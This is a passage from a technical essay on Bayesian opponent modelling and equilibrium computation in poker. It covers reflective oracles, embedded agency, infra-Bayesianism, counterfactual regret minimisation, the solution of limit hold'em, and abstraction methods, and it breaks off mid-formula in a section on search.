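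If B can predict that A will almost certainly show heads, B will show tails, and A should have predicted that. For both to predict well, at least one must intend to randomise. A strictly rational player randomises only when both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose B expects A to show heads with probability 0.127. B is indifferent only if B's payoffs make the two actions equally good at exactly that probability. After any given number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so B could have reached only finitely many predictions. If the payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the probability that they make B indifferent at one of those predictions is zero.

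Foster and Young conclude that, with probability one, at least one player's forecasts never converge to the opponent's true probabilities, and that play never settles near an equilibrium. An outside observer might not notice this, because the players' average frequencies can still approach equilibrium values.

The theorem does not apply directly to a poker match in which both sides are known to maximise chips. The argument also depends on players choosing the better action, however small its advantage. It would not apply to players who randomised whenever two actions were nearly equal, so in this respect exact maximisation makes a player harder to predict and less able to reach equilibrium.

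### Reflective oracles

Two programs cannot predict each other by simulation, because the first would simulate the second simulating the first, and neither would finish. Leike and colleagues avoid this loop by giving every player the same reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. A player can ask whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly *p*, or if the program may never finish, the oracle may answer at random.

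The oracle avoids contradictions by randomizing some of its answers. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so neither output is more likely and the random answer is consistent.

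Players can use the oracle to compare the expected payoffs of two actions. If one is better, the oracle identifies it. If they tie, the oracle answers at random, so the player randomises. Leike and colleagues proved that if a Bayesian player's prior covers every strategy computable with the oracle, the player's best strategy is also computable with the oracle. Such players therefore give positive probability to each other's strategies, and their priors also cover every ordinary computable strategy.

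Wyeth and colleagues explain why neither impossibility result applies to the class. It lacks the third of Nachbar's properties because it contains randomised strategies that no deterministic strategy in the class can shadow in this way. Foster and Young's argument fails because the class is countable, so it cannot accommodate payoffs from a continuous range, and because the oracle can make two actions tie exactly. Wyeth and colleagues also report that the 2016 paper had not fully formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game, and they supply that proof.

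No computer can implement a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that one is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answers, but no one can tell at any point how close the current guess is. Their construction takes the first *k* questions, tries answers in steps of 2^−k, runs each program for *k* steps to check for contradictions, and backtracks when it finds one. Ten questions already have about 10^30 possible tables of answers, although the search does not have to visit all of them.

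Even with an oracle, a Bayesian player who does not know the game may never learn to play it well. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always shows heads. The second player wins a third of the rounds and could easily win more. But each player's prior assigns a very high probability to never winning again after departing from the current pattern, so neither player experiments or discovers the mistake. Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis, explores enough to avoid this problem. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves that the probability that players using Thompson sampling give nearly best responses approaches one.

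### An agent inside its world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* that realizability is a problematic assumption even without an opponent. AIXI is outside the environment it models, but a real agent is part of its environment, so a complete model of that environment would have to include the agent, including the model itself.

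An agent with *m* bits of memory can be in 2^m states. A world that contains this agent and one further independent bit can be in 2^(m+1) states, so the agent cannot have a separate memory state for each state of the world.

The count does not prevent an agent from describing the world it lives in, if that world has a short description. A quine is a program that prints its own source code. It stores a template and an instruction to copy the template into itself, so it does not need an endless series of smaller copies. Both Leike's and Wyeth's constructions use this technique to let programs refer to themselves.

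Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than the world might know the world's true laws and starting conditions. It still couldn't work out most of their consequences, which it needs in order to apply Bayes' rule, because each hypothesis has to assign a probability to each observation. Limit hold'em has the same gap between knowing the rules and knowing their consequences. The rules fit on a page and determine the game's equilibria, but Bowling and colleagues needed nearly 11 terabytes to store one approximate solution.

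Another reply is that learning does not require an exact simulation. A program can predict an opponent's bets using hypotheses about the bets, without modelling the opponent's hardware or brain. The limit of 1/1,000 in the earlier example also holds for any hypothesis with that prior probability, true or false. A Bayesian forecaster therefore predicts almost as well in total as the best hypothesis it considers. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this guarantee covers only predictions. The known results about how well AIXI and its Thompson-sampling version act all assume realizability.

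In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) change the hypotheses so that each one describes a whole universe, including the agent. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations. If it learns that another agent resembles it, its own choice becomes evidence about the other's choice. Two copies of such an agent can then cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where standard game theory recommends defection. The paper again uses reflective oracles to give these agents a grain of truth about each other, so the result describes an ideal, not a program for a bounded agent.

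Some reinforcement learning researchers start from the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is always far larger than the agent. They conclude that an agent should keep adapting instead of trying to converge on a final model. Bard's filter did this on a small scale by moving its particles after every hand.

### A posterior with no true hypothesis

Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker sees every jack and considers two kinds of opponent equally likely. One bets with a jack after a pass 1% of the time, and the other does so 50% of the time. The real opponent does so 20% of the time.

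Each bluff multiplies the odds in favour of the heavy bluffer by 0.5/0.01 = 50. Each pass with a jack multiplies them by 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. One bluff and four passes therefore multiply the odds by 50 × 0.505^4, or about 3.25. After 25 jacks with five bluffs, the odds are about 364 to 1, and player 1 is 99.7 per cent sure of facing the heavy bluffer.

Player 1 then calls every bet when holding the queen, expecting each call to gain a third of a chip compared with folding. Against the real opponent, each call instead loses a third of a chip on average. More data makes player 1 more confident but does not change how it plays. If the prior had given the true rate a probability of one in a thousand and split the rest between the other two rates, the probability of the true rate would have risen to about 97 per cent after 50 jacks, ten of them bluffs.

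A posterior can also fail to settle. If the two hypotheses are bluffing rates of 1/4 and 3/4 and the true rate is 1/2, each jack multiplies the odds by 3 or by 1/3 with equal chance. After 100 jacks, a surplus of ten in one direction is common, and it produces odds of 59,049 to 1. Later jacks will eventually reverse these odds, and the reversals will never stop, so Player 1 will usually be almost certain of one rate but will continue to switch between the two.

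Demski and Garrabrant list further problems that can arise when no hypothesis is true. The agent's probabilities may not match actual frequencies, its estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be badly wrong, and it may misidentify what causes what. In poker, the hidden quantities include the opponent's cards, so an error in the model of the opponent's strategy also distorts the probabilities the agent assigns to the opponent's possible hands.

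### Do small errors cost little?

Ganzfried and Sun offer a reassuring argument in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*. They write the opponent's strategy as a probability for each deterministic strategy. Let M be the largest amount a player can win or lose, and N the number of probabilities. If every probability in the model is within

δ = ε/(MN)

of the true one, then the payoff of any reply differs from its predicted payoff by at most ε. They conclude that a player whose model is slightly wrong will do only slightly worse.

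The inequality is correct, but the accuracy it requires depends on what N counts. The text defines N as the maximum number of actions available to a player, whereas the sum in the proof is over deterministic strategies. In Kuhn poker, player 2 has 64 deterministic strategies and M is 2 chips, so guaranteeing the payoff to within 0.01 of a chip requires every probability to be correct to within 1/12,800, which is difficult but possible.

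In Leduc hold'em, M is 13 chips and one player has at least 2 × 10^43 deterministic strategies, so δ is at most about 4 × 10^−47. A looser tolerance guarantees nothing, because two opponents could have no deterministic strategy in common and still each play every strategy with a probability of at most one in a million. Their probabilities for each strategy would then differ by at most one in a million, even if one opponent bluffed constantly and the other never did. For limit hold'em, where N has trillions of digits, the bound is not useful.

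Comparing decisions instead of whole strategies gives a bound that does not depend on N. Suppose the model shifts at most a fraction *d* of the probability between actions at every information set. If the opponent acts at most T times in a hand, the probability of any set of outcomes changes by at most Td, so the expected payoff changes by at most 2MTd. In limit hold'em, T is 12 and M is 24 big blinds. An error of 1 per cent at every decision could then change the result by up to 5,760 mbb/g, while a player who always folds loses only 750. To limit the change to 50 mbb/g, the worst error would have to be below about one in 11,500. Most errors do far less harm than the bound allows, but a guarantee requires building protection into the program's reply.

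### Protecting the reply

In 2007 Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced the restricted Nash response, which treats the model as only partly reliable. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays whatever strategy does the player most harm. The player then chooses the strategy α that maximises

p × (payoff of α against the model) + (1 − p) × (payoff of α against its worst opponent)

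With *p* = 1 this is an ordinary best response, and with *p* = 0 it is equilibrium play. For any value in between, no strategy that is equally safe in the worst case can earn more against the model, because such a strategy would have a higher total.

Kuhn poker is small enough to work out the trade-off by hand. Suppose that, in the model, player 2 always bluffs with the jack after a pass and never calls a bet with the queen.

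| Probability *p* that the model holds | Player 1's reply | Chips per hand against the model | Chips per hand against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Equilibrium | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Never bet first, always call with the queen or king | +1/6 | −1/6 |
| Above 2/3 | The same, but bet every jack | +1/3 | −1/2 |

Moving from equilibrium to the middle reply gains 2/9 of a chip if the model is right and adds 1/9 to the worst loss. Moving on to the full best response gains only another 1/6 and adds 1/3 to the worst loss. A player who is not very sure of the model should therefore exploit the bluffing but not the folded queens.

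Hold'em has far more strategies to choose from, and the trade-off is more favourable. Ganzfried and Sun report that *p* was typically 0.95 or 0.99 there, and that the resulting strategies won nearly as much as a full best response but had much smaller worst-case losses. Allowing for a small probability of a hostile opponent probably matters so much because a full best response can lose heavily in the many situations where the model is little better than a guess.

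Ganzfried and Sun consider it too conservative to plan for a perfect opponent, and would prefer to allow only for opponents close to the model. Their objection is strong when the program has a lot of data about an opponent who does not adapt, but weaker when the opponent can study the program's replies. A single value of *p* is also crude, because a program may have seen an opponent's opening bets hundreds of times but never seen a particular river decision. Johanson and Bowling addressed this in 2009 by giving each information set its own value of *p*, which rises with the number of observations there.

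### Planning for a set of possibilities

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, builds the same caution into the hypotheses. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, each hypothesis must assign an exact probability to every observation, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The agent chooses the plan whose worst expected payoff across the set is highest. The true distribution only has to be somewhere in the set, so a hypothesis can specify that the opponent always bets a king after a pass and leave everything else unspecified.

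Suppose player 1 holds the queen, faces a bet, and knows only that player 2 bluffs with between 20 and 50 per cent of jacks. Calling gains a third of a chip on average if the rate is 50 per cent and loses a third if it is 20 per cent, so player 1, planning for the worst case, folds. If the range is 40 to 90 per cent, calling gains at least 1/7 of a chip on average, and player 1 calls. The restricted Nash response applies the same worst-case planning to the set of all mixtures that give the model weight *p* and some other strategy the remaining weight.

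An agent that redoes its worst-case reasoning after each observation can contradict itself. Suppose player 1 knows nothing about how often player 2 bluffs. After player 2 bets, the worst case for player 1 is that player 2 never bluffs, so player 1 folds every queen. Before the deal, however, player 1 can see that player 2 could exploit this plan by bluffing constantly. If player 1 also never bets first, it loses 1/6 of a chip per hand in the worst case, compared with 1/18 if it calls with a queen one time in three. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this contradiction by also tracking how the plan performs in situations that did not occur, so that later decisions agree with the original plan.

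This approach makes the agent cautious. A large set almost certainly contains the true environment, but it also contains harmful ones that determine the agent's choice even if they are very unlikely. If the set contains every opponent strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, the best plan is an equilibrium strategy, and the agent gains nothing from having a model. Solving a game against the least favourable member of the set also takes more computation than finding a single best response.

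### Choosing among prepared replies

A bounded agent can do this heavier computation before the match. In 2013 Bard and three colleagues described a limit hold'em program that stores a small portfolio of robust responses, each computed in advance against a different opponent. During play it estimates how much each response would earn against the current opponent and shifts towards those with the highest estimates.

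The program never estimates the opponent's strategy, so it does not need a hypothesis that matches that strategy. It only has to learn which of a few stored strategies earns the most, and whatever the opponent's strategy, there is a best one among them. It can also learn about several strategies from one hand, because it can calculate how likely each was to make the bets the program made and reweight the result to estimate what each would have earned.

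Suppose the portfolio contained the three replies in the Kuhn table, and player 2 stopped bluffing and began to call every bet with the queen. The program would move back towards equilibrium without having to identify what had changed, because the second reply would now lose 1/6 of a chip per hand and the third 1/2, while equilibrium play would lose only 1/18. Bard and colleagues found that their program would have won the limit hold'em event for exploiting opponents at the 2011 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

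A portfolio limits what the program can win, because the program can do no better than the portfolio's most suitable strategy against a given opponent. If none of the stored responses targets an opponent's weakness, the program will fail to exploit most of that weakness, however many hands they play.

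## Computing a strategy without modelling the opponent

The first competitive hold'em programs did not use a prior over opponent strategies, the part of the exact model that becomes too large for any computer to handle. Their programmers instead looked for a strategy that no opponent could beat by much. In a two-player zero-sum game, that means a strategy close to a Nash equilibrium.

The card odds are still exact because they follow from the rules. The program also still uses Bayes' rule, since the value of a call depends on which hands the opponent would bet. But it now calculates the opponent's betting probabilities rather than taking them as an input. It does this by working out a strategy for both seats at once, treating each as the other's opponent.

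Koller and Pfeffer (1995), in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, point out that a player loses nothing by revealing an equilibrium strategy. This matters for a program because an opponent might read its code or deduce its strategy through intensive testing.

A strategy computed without modelling the opponent gives up some of the profit available from weak opponents. In tests by Bowling and colleagues, a near-equilibrium strategy won only 19 mbb/g (thousandths of a big blind per game) from a 2009 program that would have lost 441 mbb/g to its worst-case opponent.

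In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game on average against any opponent. This guarantee also disappears with three or more players. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them one chip. If all three toss fair coins, nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, and everyone breaks even on average. Always showing heads is also an equilibrium if all three do it. But if one player tosses a fair coin while the other two always show heads, the first player is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one chip per round, even though all three are following equilibrium strategies.

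### Regret matching

The usual way to compute such a strategy is to have a program play against itself and record its regrets. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains the idea with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. A player who plays rock against paper loses $1. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won $1, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors.

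Regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, chooses each action with probability proportional to its total positive regret. The player therefore shows paper next with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If the player shows scissors and loses to rock, the new regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 1, 2 and 0, which bring the totals to 1, 3 and 2. The probabilities for the third round are then 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

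An opponent who knew this rule could predict the player's bias in each round and exploit it. But when both players in a two-player zero-sum game follow the rule, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 has won *u* per round on average, and each player's regret per round is below ε. Then no fixed strategy would have won player 1 more than *u* + ε per round against player 2's average strategy, and no fixed strategy for player 2 would have held player 1's average strategy below *u* − ε. So neither player can gain more than 2ε per round by switching from their average strategy while the other keeps theirs.

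### Two iterations at one decision

Applied directly to poker, regret matching would need a running total for every deterministic strategy, which is infeasible even in Leduc hold'em. In 2007 Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that a program can keep separate regrets at each information set instead. Their algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), gives action *a* at information set I the value

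v(I, a) = Σ_h w(h) u(h, a)

where the sum runs over the game states *h* in the information set. The weight w(h) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions lead to *h*, leaving out the player's own actions. The term u(h, a) is the average payoff if the player takes action *a* there and both sides then follow their current strategies. The regret for *a* is this value minus the value of the player's current mixture of actions. The program adds it to a running total and uses regret matching to set the probabilities for the next iteration.

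In Kuhn poker, player 1 can hold the queen, pass, and then face a bet. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king. Each of these two deals has probability 1/6. The program starts by giving every action in the game a probability of 1/2.

In the first iteration, player 2 bets half the time with either card, so each card has weight 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. Folding is worth −1 × 2/12 = −1/6, and calling is worth 2/12 − 2/12 = 0. The current mixture is worth −1/12, so calling has a regret of 1/12 and folding has a regret of −1/12. Since only calling has positive regret, player 1 calls every time in the second iteration.

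Player 2 has meanwhile made the same kind of calculation. Because player 1 called half the time, betting the jack lost half a chip on average, while passing lost one chip. Player 2 therefore bets every jack in the second iteration, and every king for a similar reason.

| | First iteration | Second iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2's chance of betting, with either card | 1/2 | 1 |
| Weight of each card | 1/12 | 1/6 |
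| Value of folding | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| Value of calling | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1's current chance of calling | 1/2 | 1 |
| Value of the current mixture | −1/12 | 0 |
| Total regret for folding afterwards | −1/12 | −5/12 |
| Total regret for calling afterwards | 1/12 | 1/12 |

In the second iteration player 1 also bets every queen straight away, so player 1's own strategy never leads to this decision. The program still updates it, because the weights leave out player 1's probabilities. The regrets are counterfactual because they measure what each action would be worth if the player had tried to reach the decision.

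Once player 2 bets every king, regret for calling grows when player 2 bluffs with more than one jack in three, the equilibrium rate, and regret for folding grows when player 2 bluffs less often than that. Each player's adjustments push the other back towards the equilibrium, though the current strategies may keep overshooting it.

CFR therefore returns the average strategy, which weights each iteration's probabilities at a decision by how likely the player's own actions were to lead there. Player 1 never passed the queen in the second iteration, so that iteration has zero weight at this decision, and the average strategy after two iterations still calls half the time.

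### Why the regrets fit in memory

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets. A program can therefore reduce its regret for every deterministic strategy, including those it has never listed, by reducing the regret at each information set separately.

For each action, the program stores only the total regret and a running sum for the average strategy, which takes 24 numbers per player in Kuhn poker and fewer than 900 in Leduc. Storage grows in proportion to the number of information sets, not with its square as in linear programming.

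### What CFR+ changes

Using a running total of regret can make the program slow to adapt. In the example, suppose player 2 bets every jack until the hundredth iteration and then stops bluffing. By then the total regret for folding is about −33. Player 2 now bets only kings, and the total rises by only 1/6 per iteration, so player 1 keeps calling every bet for 199 more iterations before the total becomes positive.

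CFR+, an algorithm by Oskari Tammelin, resets any negative total to zero after each update. With this reset, the total for folding rises from 0 to 1/6 in the first iteration after the change, while the total for calling is still 1/12, so player 1 immediately starts folding two times in three.

In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015), Tammelin, Burch and colleagues list three other changes. CFR+ updates the two players in turn, whereas the original algorithm updates both at once. It goes through the whole game in every iteration, while most versions of CFR sample part of it. When averaging strategies, it weights iteration *t* in proportion to *t*, so the poor early strategies count for little.

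CFR+ converges much faster than CFR in practice, but its proven worst-case rate is no better. Tammelin and colleagues partly explain this by proving that the resetting rule also performs well when compared in hindsight with strategies that switch action a limited number of times, whereas ordinary regret matching can do very badly compared with a strategy that switches once. Theoretical work continues with *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (2026), which is about the effect of updating the players in turn. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speed-up from compiling a game in advance for a graphics processor.

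### The solution of limit hold'em

Limit hold'em has 1.38 × 10^13 information sets after equivalent hands are merged. The largest simplified version solved by 2012 had 3.8 × 10^10. Storing the regrets and the average strategy for the full game would take 262 terabytes, even with four-byte numbers.

Bowling, Tammelin and their colleagues fitted the computation into 10.9 terabytes of disk space. They scaled the values and rounded them to whole numbers, and did not store an average strategy. They also placed similar hands next to each other, predicted each value from those before it, and stored only the prediction errors, in compressed form. This compression suits CFR+ because CFR+ reads through all the values in order, whereas a sampling method would jump between them.

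They then divided the game into 110,565 parts, one for each combination of flop and betting up to the end of the flop round. A cluster of 200 machines, each with 24 processor cores, worked on these parts in parallel. Each iteration took about an hour. The program ran for 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days, which is 900 years of work for a single core.

The resulting strategy, which they named Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. No theorem guaranteed a value this low. For a game of this size and this number of iterations, the general convergence theorem for CFR+ allows an error of more than 10^13 big blinds per game. The theorem also applies to the average strategy, whereas Bowling and colleagues used the strategy from the last iteration because it turned out to be less exploitable. They know the strategy's exploitability only because they could compute a best response to it.

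The solution also settled some arguments among poker players. The dealer, who acts last in every round after the first, has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g. As the dealer, the strategy almost never opens by calling, which agrees with conventional advice. But when it is the dealer and holds a pair of aces, it makes the last permitted raise before the flop less than 0.01 per cent of the time, whereas some strong human players would make that raise with many different hands.

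### What "solved" means

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". A game is weakly solved when someone has found a strategy for each player that earns at least the game's value from the starting position. Such a strategy need not take full advantage of an opponent's earlier mistakes. Strong solutions, which give the right play from every legal position, exist for some games without hidden information. A strong solution has no clear meaning in poker, because the value of a later position depends on the players' ranges when they reach it.

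The word "essentially" allows for the remaining error. Bowling and colleagues imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands, and always plays the best response to the strategy. A single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average result over a lifetime has a standard error of 0.64 mbb/g. If the strategy loses no more than 1 mbb/g to this opponent, the opponent still has at least a one in twenty chance of ending up behind, so a lifetime of play is too short to tell the strategy reliably from a perfect one.

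Koller and Pfeffer had this kind of game in mind in 1997 when they wrote that full-scale poker would probably never be solved. Pena (1999) quotes their reasons in *Koller and Pfeffer's work*. Their program could solve games with tens of thousands of nodes, while the tree for five-card draw had over 10^25. They thought the algorithms were already fairly efficient for the size of the tree, and that the trees were too large.

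That was a fair account of linear programming, but they did not foresee a method whose memory grew only in proportion to the number of information sets. Still, their forecast has not failed completely. Five-card draw, their example, has a game tree about 30 million times the size of limit hold'em's, and the largest no-limit games are far larger still.

### Merging hands

If a game is still too large to solve, a program can solve a smaller game, called an abstraction, and use the resulting strategy in the original. In *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games*, Johanson, Burch and colleagues (2013) describe this strategy as optimal in the abstract game but suboptimal in the real one.

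A program can merge some situations without loss. Before the flop, the suits of a player's two cards matter only in whether they match, so the 1,326 possible hands reduce to 169: 13 pairs, 78 combinations of two ranks in the same suit, and the same 78 in different suits. After the flop, a program can merge two situations without loss only if renaming the suits turns all the cards in one, including the shared cards, into those of the other. There are only 24 ways to rename four suits, so this reduces the number of situations by at most a factor of 24.

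Shrinking the game further requires merging hands that differ. In 2003, Billings, Burch and colleagues produced the first complete approximations of equilibrium play for full-scale poker by reducing two-player hold'em from about 10^18 states to about 10^7. They solved the reduced games by linear programming, and the resulting programs could beat strong human players.

Zinkevich and colleagues used a finer grouping. They divided the possible hands before the flop into ten equal groups, then divided each group into ten again after the flop, the turn and the river. They sorted the hands by the average of the squared chance of winning once all the cards are out. Squaring separates hands that the plain average would put together. Suppose one hand will have a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever cards come, while another is equally likely to become a certain win or a certain loss. Both average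 0.5, but the average square is 0.25 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The second hand is easier to play well, because its holder will know by the end whether to bet or fold.

The abstract game had 57 million information sets. Each iteration sampled one sequence of groups for each player and updated only the 6,378 information sets that could occur with them. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the strategy was exploitable by 2.2 mbb/g within the abstract game. That figure measures how well the algorithm solved the abstract game. In real hold'em, an opponent can distinguish between hands that the program has merged, and so can win more than this.

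In this scheme, a player on the river still remembers which group the hand belonged to in each earlier round. There are 10,000 sequences of groups across all the rounds, but each sequence of earlier groups leaves only ten groups for the river. If the player could forget the earlier rounds, the program could use 10,000 groups to describe the current hand. CFR's guarantee assumes perfect recall, however, so it no longer holds if the player forgets. Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues (2009) accept this loss in *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall* because they find that abstractions that allow forgetting produce better play in practice.

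### Leaving out bets

In no-limit hold'em, the program also has to limit the bet sizes it considers. A typical abstraction allows a bet equal to the pot, a bet of all the player's chips, and perhaps one or two other sizes. Since the opponent can still bet any amount, the program must translate each real bet into one in the abstract game.

*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) describes a rule from a 2007 competition program. If an opponent's bet *b* lies between two known sizes *a* and *c*, the program compares b/a with c/b and treats the bet as the size that gives the smaller ratio. For example, if the known bets are 100 and 400 chips and the opponent bets 190, the ratios are 1.9 and about 2.1, so the program treats the bet as 100.

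A call of 100 into a pot that now appears to hold 200 is profitable if the program wins more than a third of the time. With a hand that wins 35 per cent of the time, calling appears to gain 5 chips on average. The real call costs 190 to win 290, so it loses 22 chips on average.

An opponent who worked out the rule could do more damage. The boundary here is 200 chips. The opponent could bet 199 with strong hands, which the program would call as readily as a bet of 100, and 201 with weak hands, which the program would fold to as if facing 400.

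### When a finer abstraction is worse

Waugh and colleagues found many cases in Leduc hold'em where a more detailed abstraction did not give a better strategy. The game is small enough that they could measure exploitability exactly.

In one test, both players could tell nothing about the shared card except whether it paired their private card. When the abstraction also treated a private jack and queen as the same, the first player's solution was exploitable by 272 thousandths of a small bet per hand. When both players could tell all three ranks apart, the figure rose to 360. In a no-limit version, the figure was 238 when the abstraction allowed only all-in bets. Adding a pot-sized bet raised it to 373, but allowing four bet sizes lowered it to 94.

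Waugh and colleagues explain the effect with a small game in which one player chooses a row and the other a column. The numbers are the row player's winnings.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

The row player's best strategy is to choose B with probability 8/9, which guarantees an average of at least 5.33. Suppose the abstraction leaves out columns c and d. Choosing B with any probability of 5/8 or more then appears to guarantee 7. In the real game, the guarantee ranges from 3.75 to 5.33 across these strategies, which include the best one.

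If the abstraction includes column c as well, the solution is to choose B with probability 6/11, which appears to guarantee 6.36. In the real game, the column player can choose d, and the row player then gets only 3.27, which is worse than every solution of the coarser game.

The extra column does harm because c is the best reply to B, while d is the best reply to A. With c in the model and d missing, B's worst result is correctly shown as 5, but A's is shown as 2 when it is really 0. A therefore looks safer than it is, and the solution puts more weight on it.

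Giving the player more choices in the model can also lower the player's guarantee in the real game. If the model contains only row B and column c, the player chooses B, which guarantees 5 in the real game. If the model also contains row A, the player always chooses A, because it yields 8 against c. The real opponent can choose other columns, however, so A guarantees only 0.

Waugh and colleagues also prove that refining a player's own abstraction cannot make the resulting strategy more exploitable if the opponent keeps every option of the real game. In Leduc, such refinement steadily reduced exploitability, from 219 when the abstraction ignored the private card's rank to 55 when it distinguished all three ranks. But the program must then represent the opponent's choices in full, which is usually impractical in games that need abstraction.

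These exceptions do not show that larger abstractions are usually worse. Waugh and colleagues note that, roughly speaking, the program with the largest abstract game had won the annual competition each year. But its opponents were also programs, which did not necessarily look for the weaknesses that a best response would find.

### Laskey's small worlds

An agent that makes forecasts has an advantage over a program that solves an abstract game, because it can learn from events that its model is wrong. *The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey, 1992) builds a general theory of simplified models on this kind of feedback. Ideally, Laskey's agent would average over a large set of models, weighted by their posterior probabilities, but it can compute with only two at a time.

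Laskey's agent makes each forecast with its current model and picks an alternative model at random. For each of the two, it multiplies the model's prior probability by the probability of all observations so far under that model, then keeps the model with the higher product. It never has to sum these products over all the models, as it would to compute a posterior probability with Bayes' rule.

Laskey proves that if the set of models is finite, one of them is true, and the search keeps returning to every model, the agent's forecasts converge to those of the true model. They therefore also converge to the forecasts of the average that the agent could not compute. If no model is true, the agent may settle on the one with the best average logarithmic score, which rewards a model for giving high probability to what happened.

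However, the agent has to remember the whole record to score each new model. Laskey therefore considers an agent that compares two models only on a trial period of new observations. This agent never settles permanently on one model. Suppose player 2 in Kuhn poker bluffs with 20 per cent of jacks, and the agent compares this rate with a rate of 50 per cent that it considers equally likely beforehand. In a trial of five visible jacks, two or more bluffs make it drop the true rate, which happens 26 per cent of the time. With 50 jacks, it drops the true rate only 1.4 per cent of the time, but an agent that starts with a bad model has to keep it ten times as long. Laskey suggests starting with short trials and lengthening them.

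The theory describes forecasting, so it does not cover an opponent who chooses actions to exploit the model. The convergence result also gives no rate of convergence. Laskey notes that good short-term forecasts depend on how the agent picks the alternatives, but leaves open how it should pick them.

### Choosing what to ignore

*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) points out that picking a good simplified model of a game is circular, since one needs to know the equilibrium to tell which differences between hands matter. Brown and colleagues avoid this problem by training neural networks to approximate CFR's behaviour in the full game, without manually grouping hands.

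Li and Huang (2026), in *Abstraction Agent*, instead ask a large language model which differences between hands matter. The model reads a description of the game in ordinary language and proposes several features, such as how close a hand is to the best possible one or how easily a later card could overtake it. For each feature, it describes situations that should score 0, 0.5 and 1, so that scores from separate requests are comparable. The model then scores every hand, and ordinary code discards redundant features and groups hands with similar scores. CFR solves the resulting abstract game, and the language model takes no part in play.

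Li and Huang tested the method with GPT-5.5 on two no-limit hold'em positions with one card to come. They compared it with grouping hands by their average chance of winning against a random hand, and computed exploitability in the unabstracted game.

| Number of groups | Exploitability relative to grouping by chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 20 | 28 per cent higher |
| 50 | 22 per cent lower |
| 100 | 62 per cent lower |

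With few groups, the chance of winning is the most useful fact about a hand. Once there are enough groups to separate strong hands from weak ones, other features can distinguish hands that win equally often but need different play. A conventional method that also measures how much each hand's chances vary with the last card did better still. With 50 groups, its exploitability was about half that of the language model's grouping in one position and just over a third in the other. The conventional method needs code to evaluate every hand against every possible last card, which the new method doesn't need.

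The results depended on the language model. With two smaller open-weight models, the groupings were worse than the simple baseline at both 50 and 100 groups.

To check that GPT-5.5 was not just repeating published poker advice, Li and Huang invented a betting game about rovers that cross different kinds of terrain. The method beat a simple ranking by expected distance at every size they tried, and roughly matched the more detailed conventional method. This is good evidence that the model can work from rules alone, but the test may be easier than poker because its rules already describe each rover by three numbers. In poker, somebody has to discover which properties of a hand to measure.

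## Solving only the part of the game being played

A strategy for a whole abstract game covers millions of situations, but a single hand of poker passes through only a few of them. A chess program avoids this waste by searching only when it has to move. It looks a few moves ahead, estimates the value of each position it reaches, and works back to the best move. Poker programs could not do this until researchers found a substitute for the value of a position.

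### Why chess-style search fails

Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), use rock-paper-scissors, played in turn, to explain the problem. Player 1 chooses first, and player 2 chooses without seeing player 1's choice. Suppose player 1 searches one move ahead and assumes that player 2 will then play the equilibrium strategy, which gives each option a probability of 1/3. Rock, paper and scissors all appear to be worth 0, so player 1 might as well always play rock. But player 2 can respond by always playing paper, and rock is then worth −1.

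The position after rock has no fixed value, because player 2 can't react to the rock itself but can react to how often player 1 plays it. Suppose player 1 plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. Player 2's best reply then holds player 1 to

V(r, p, s) = min(p − s, s − r, r − p)

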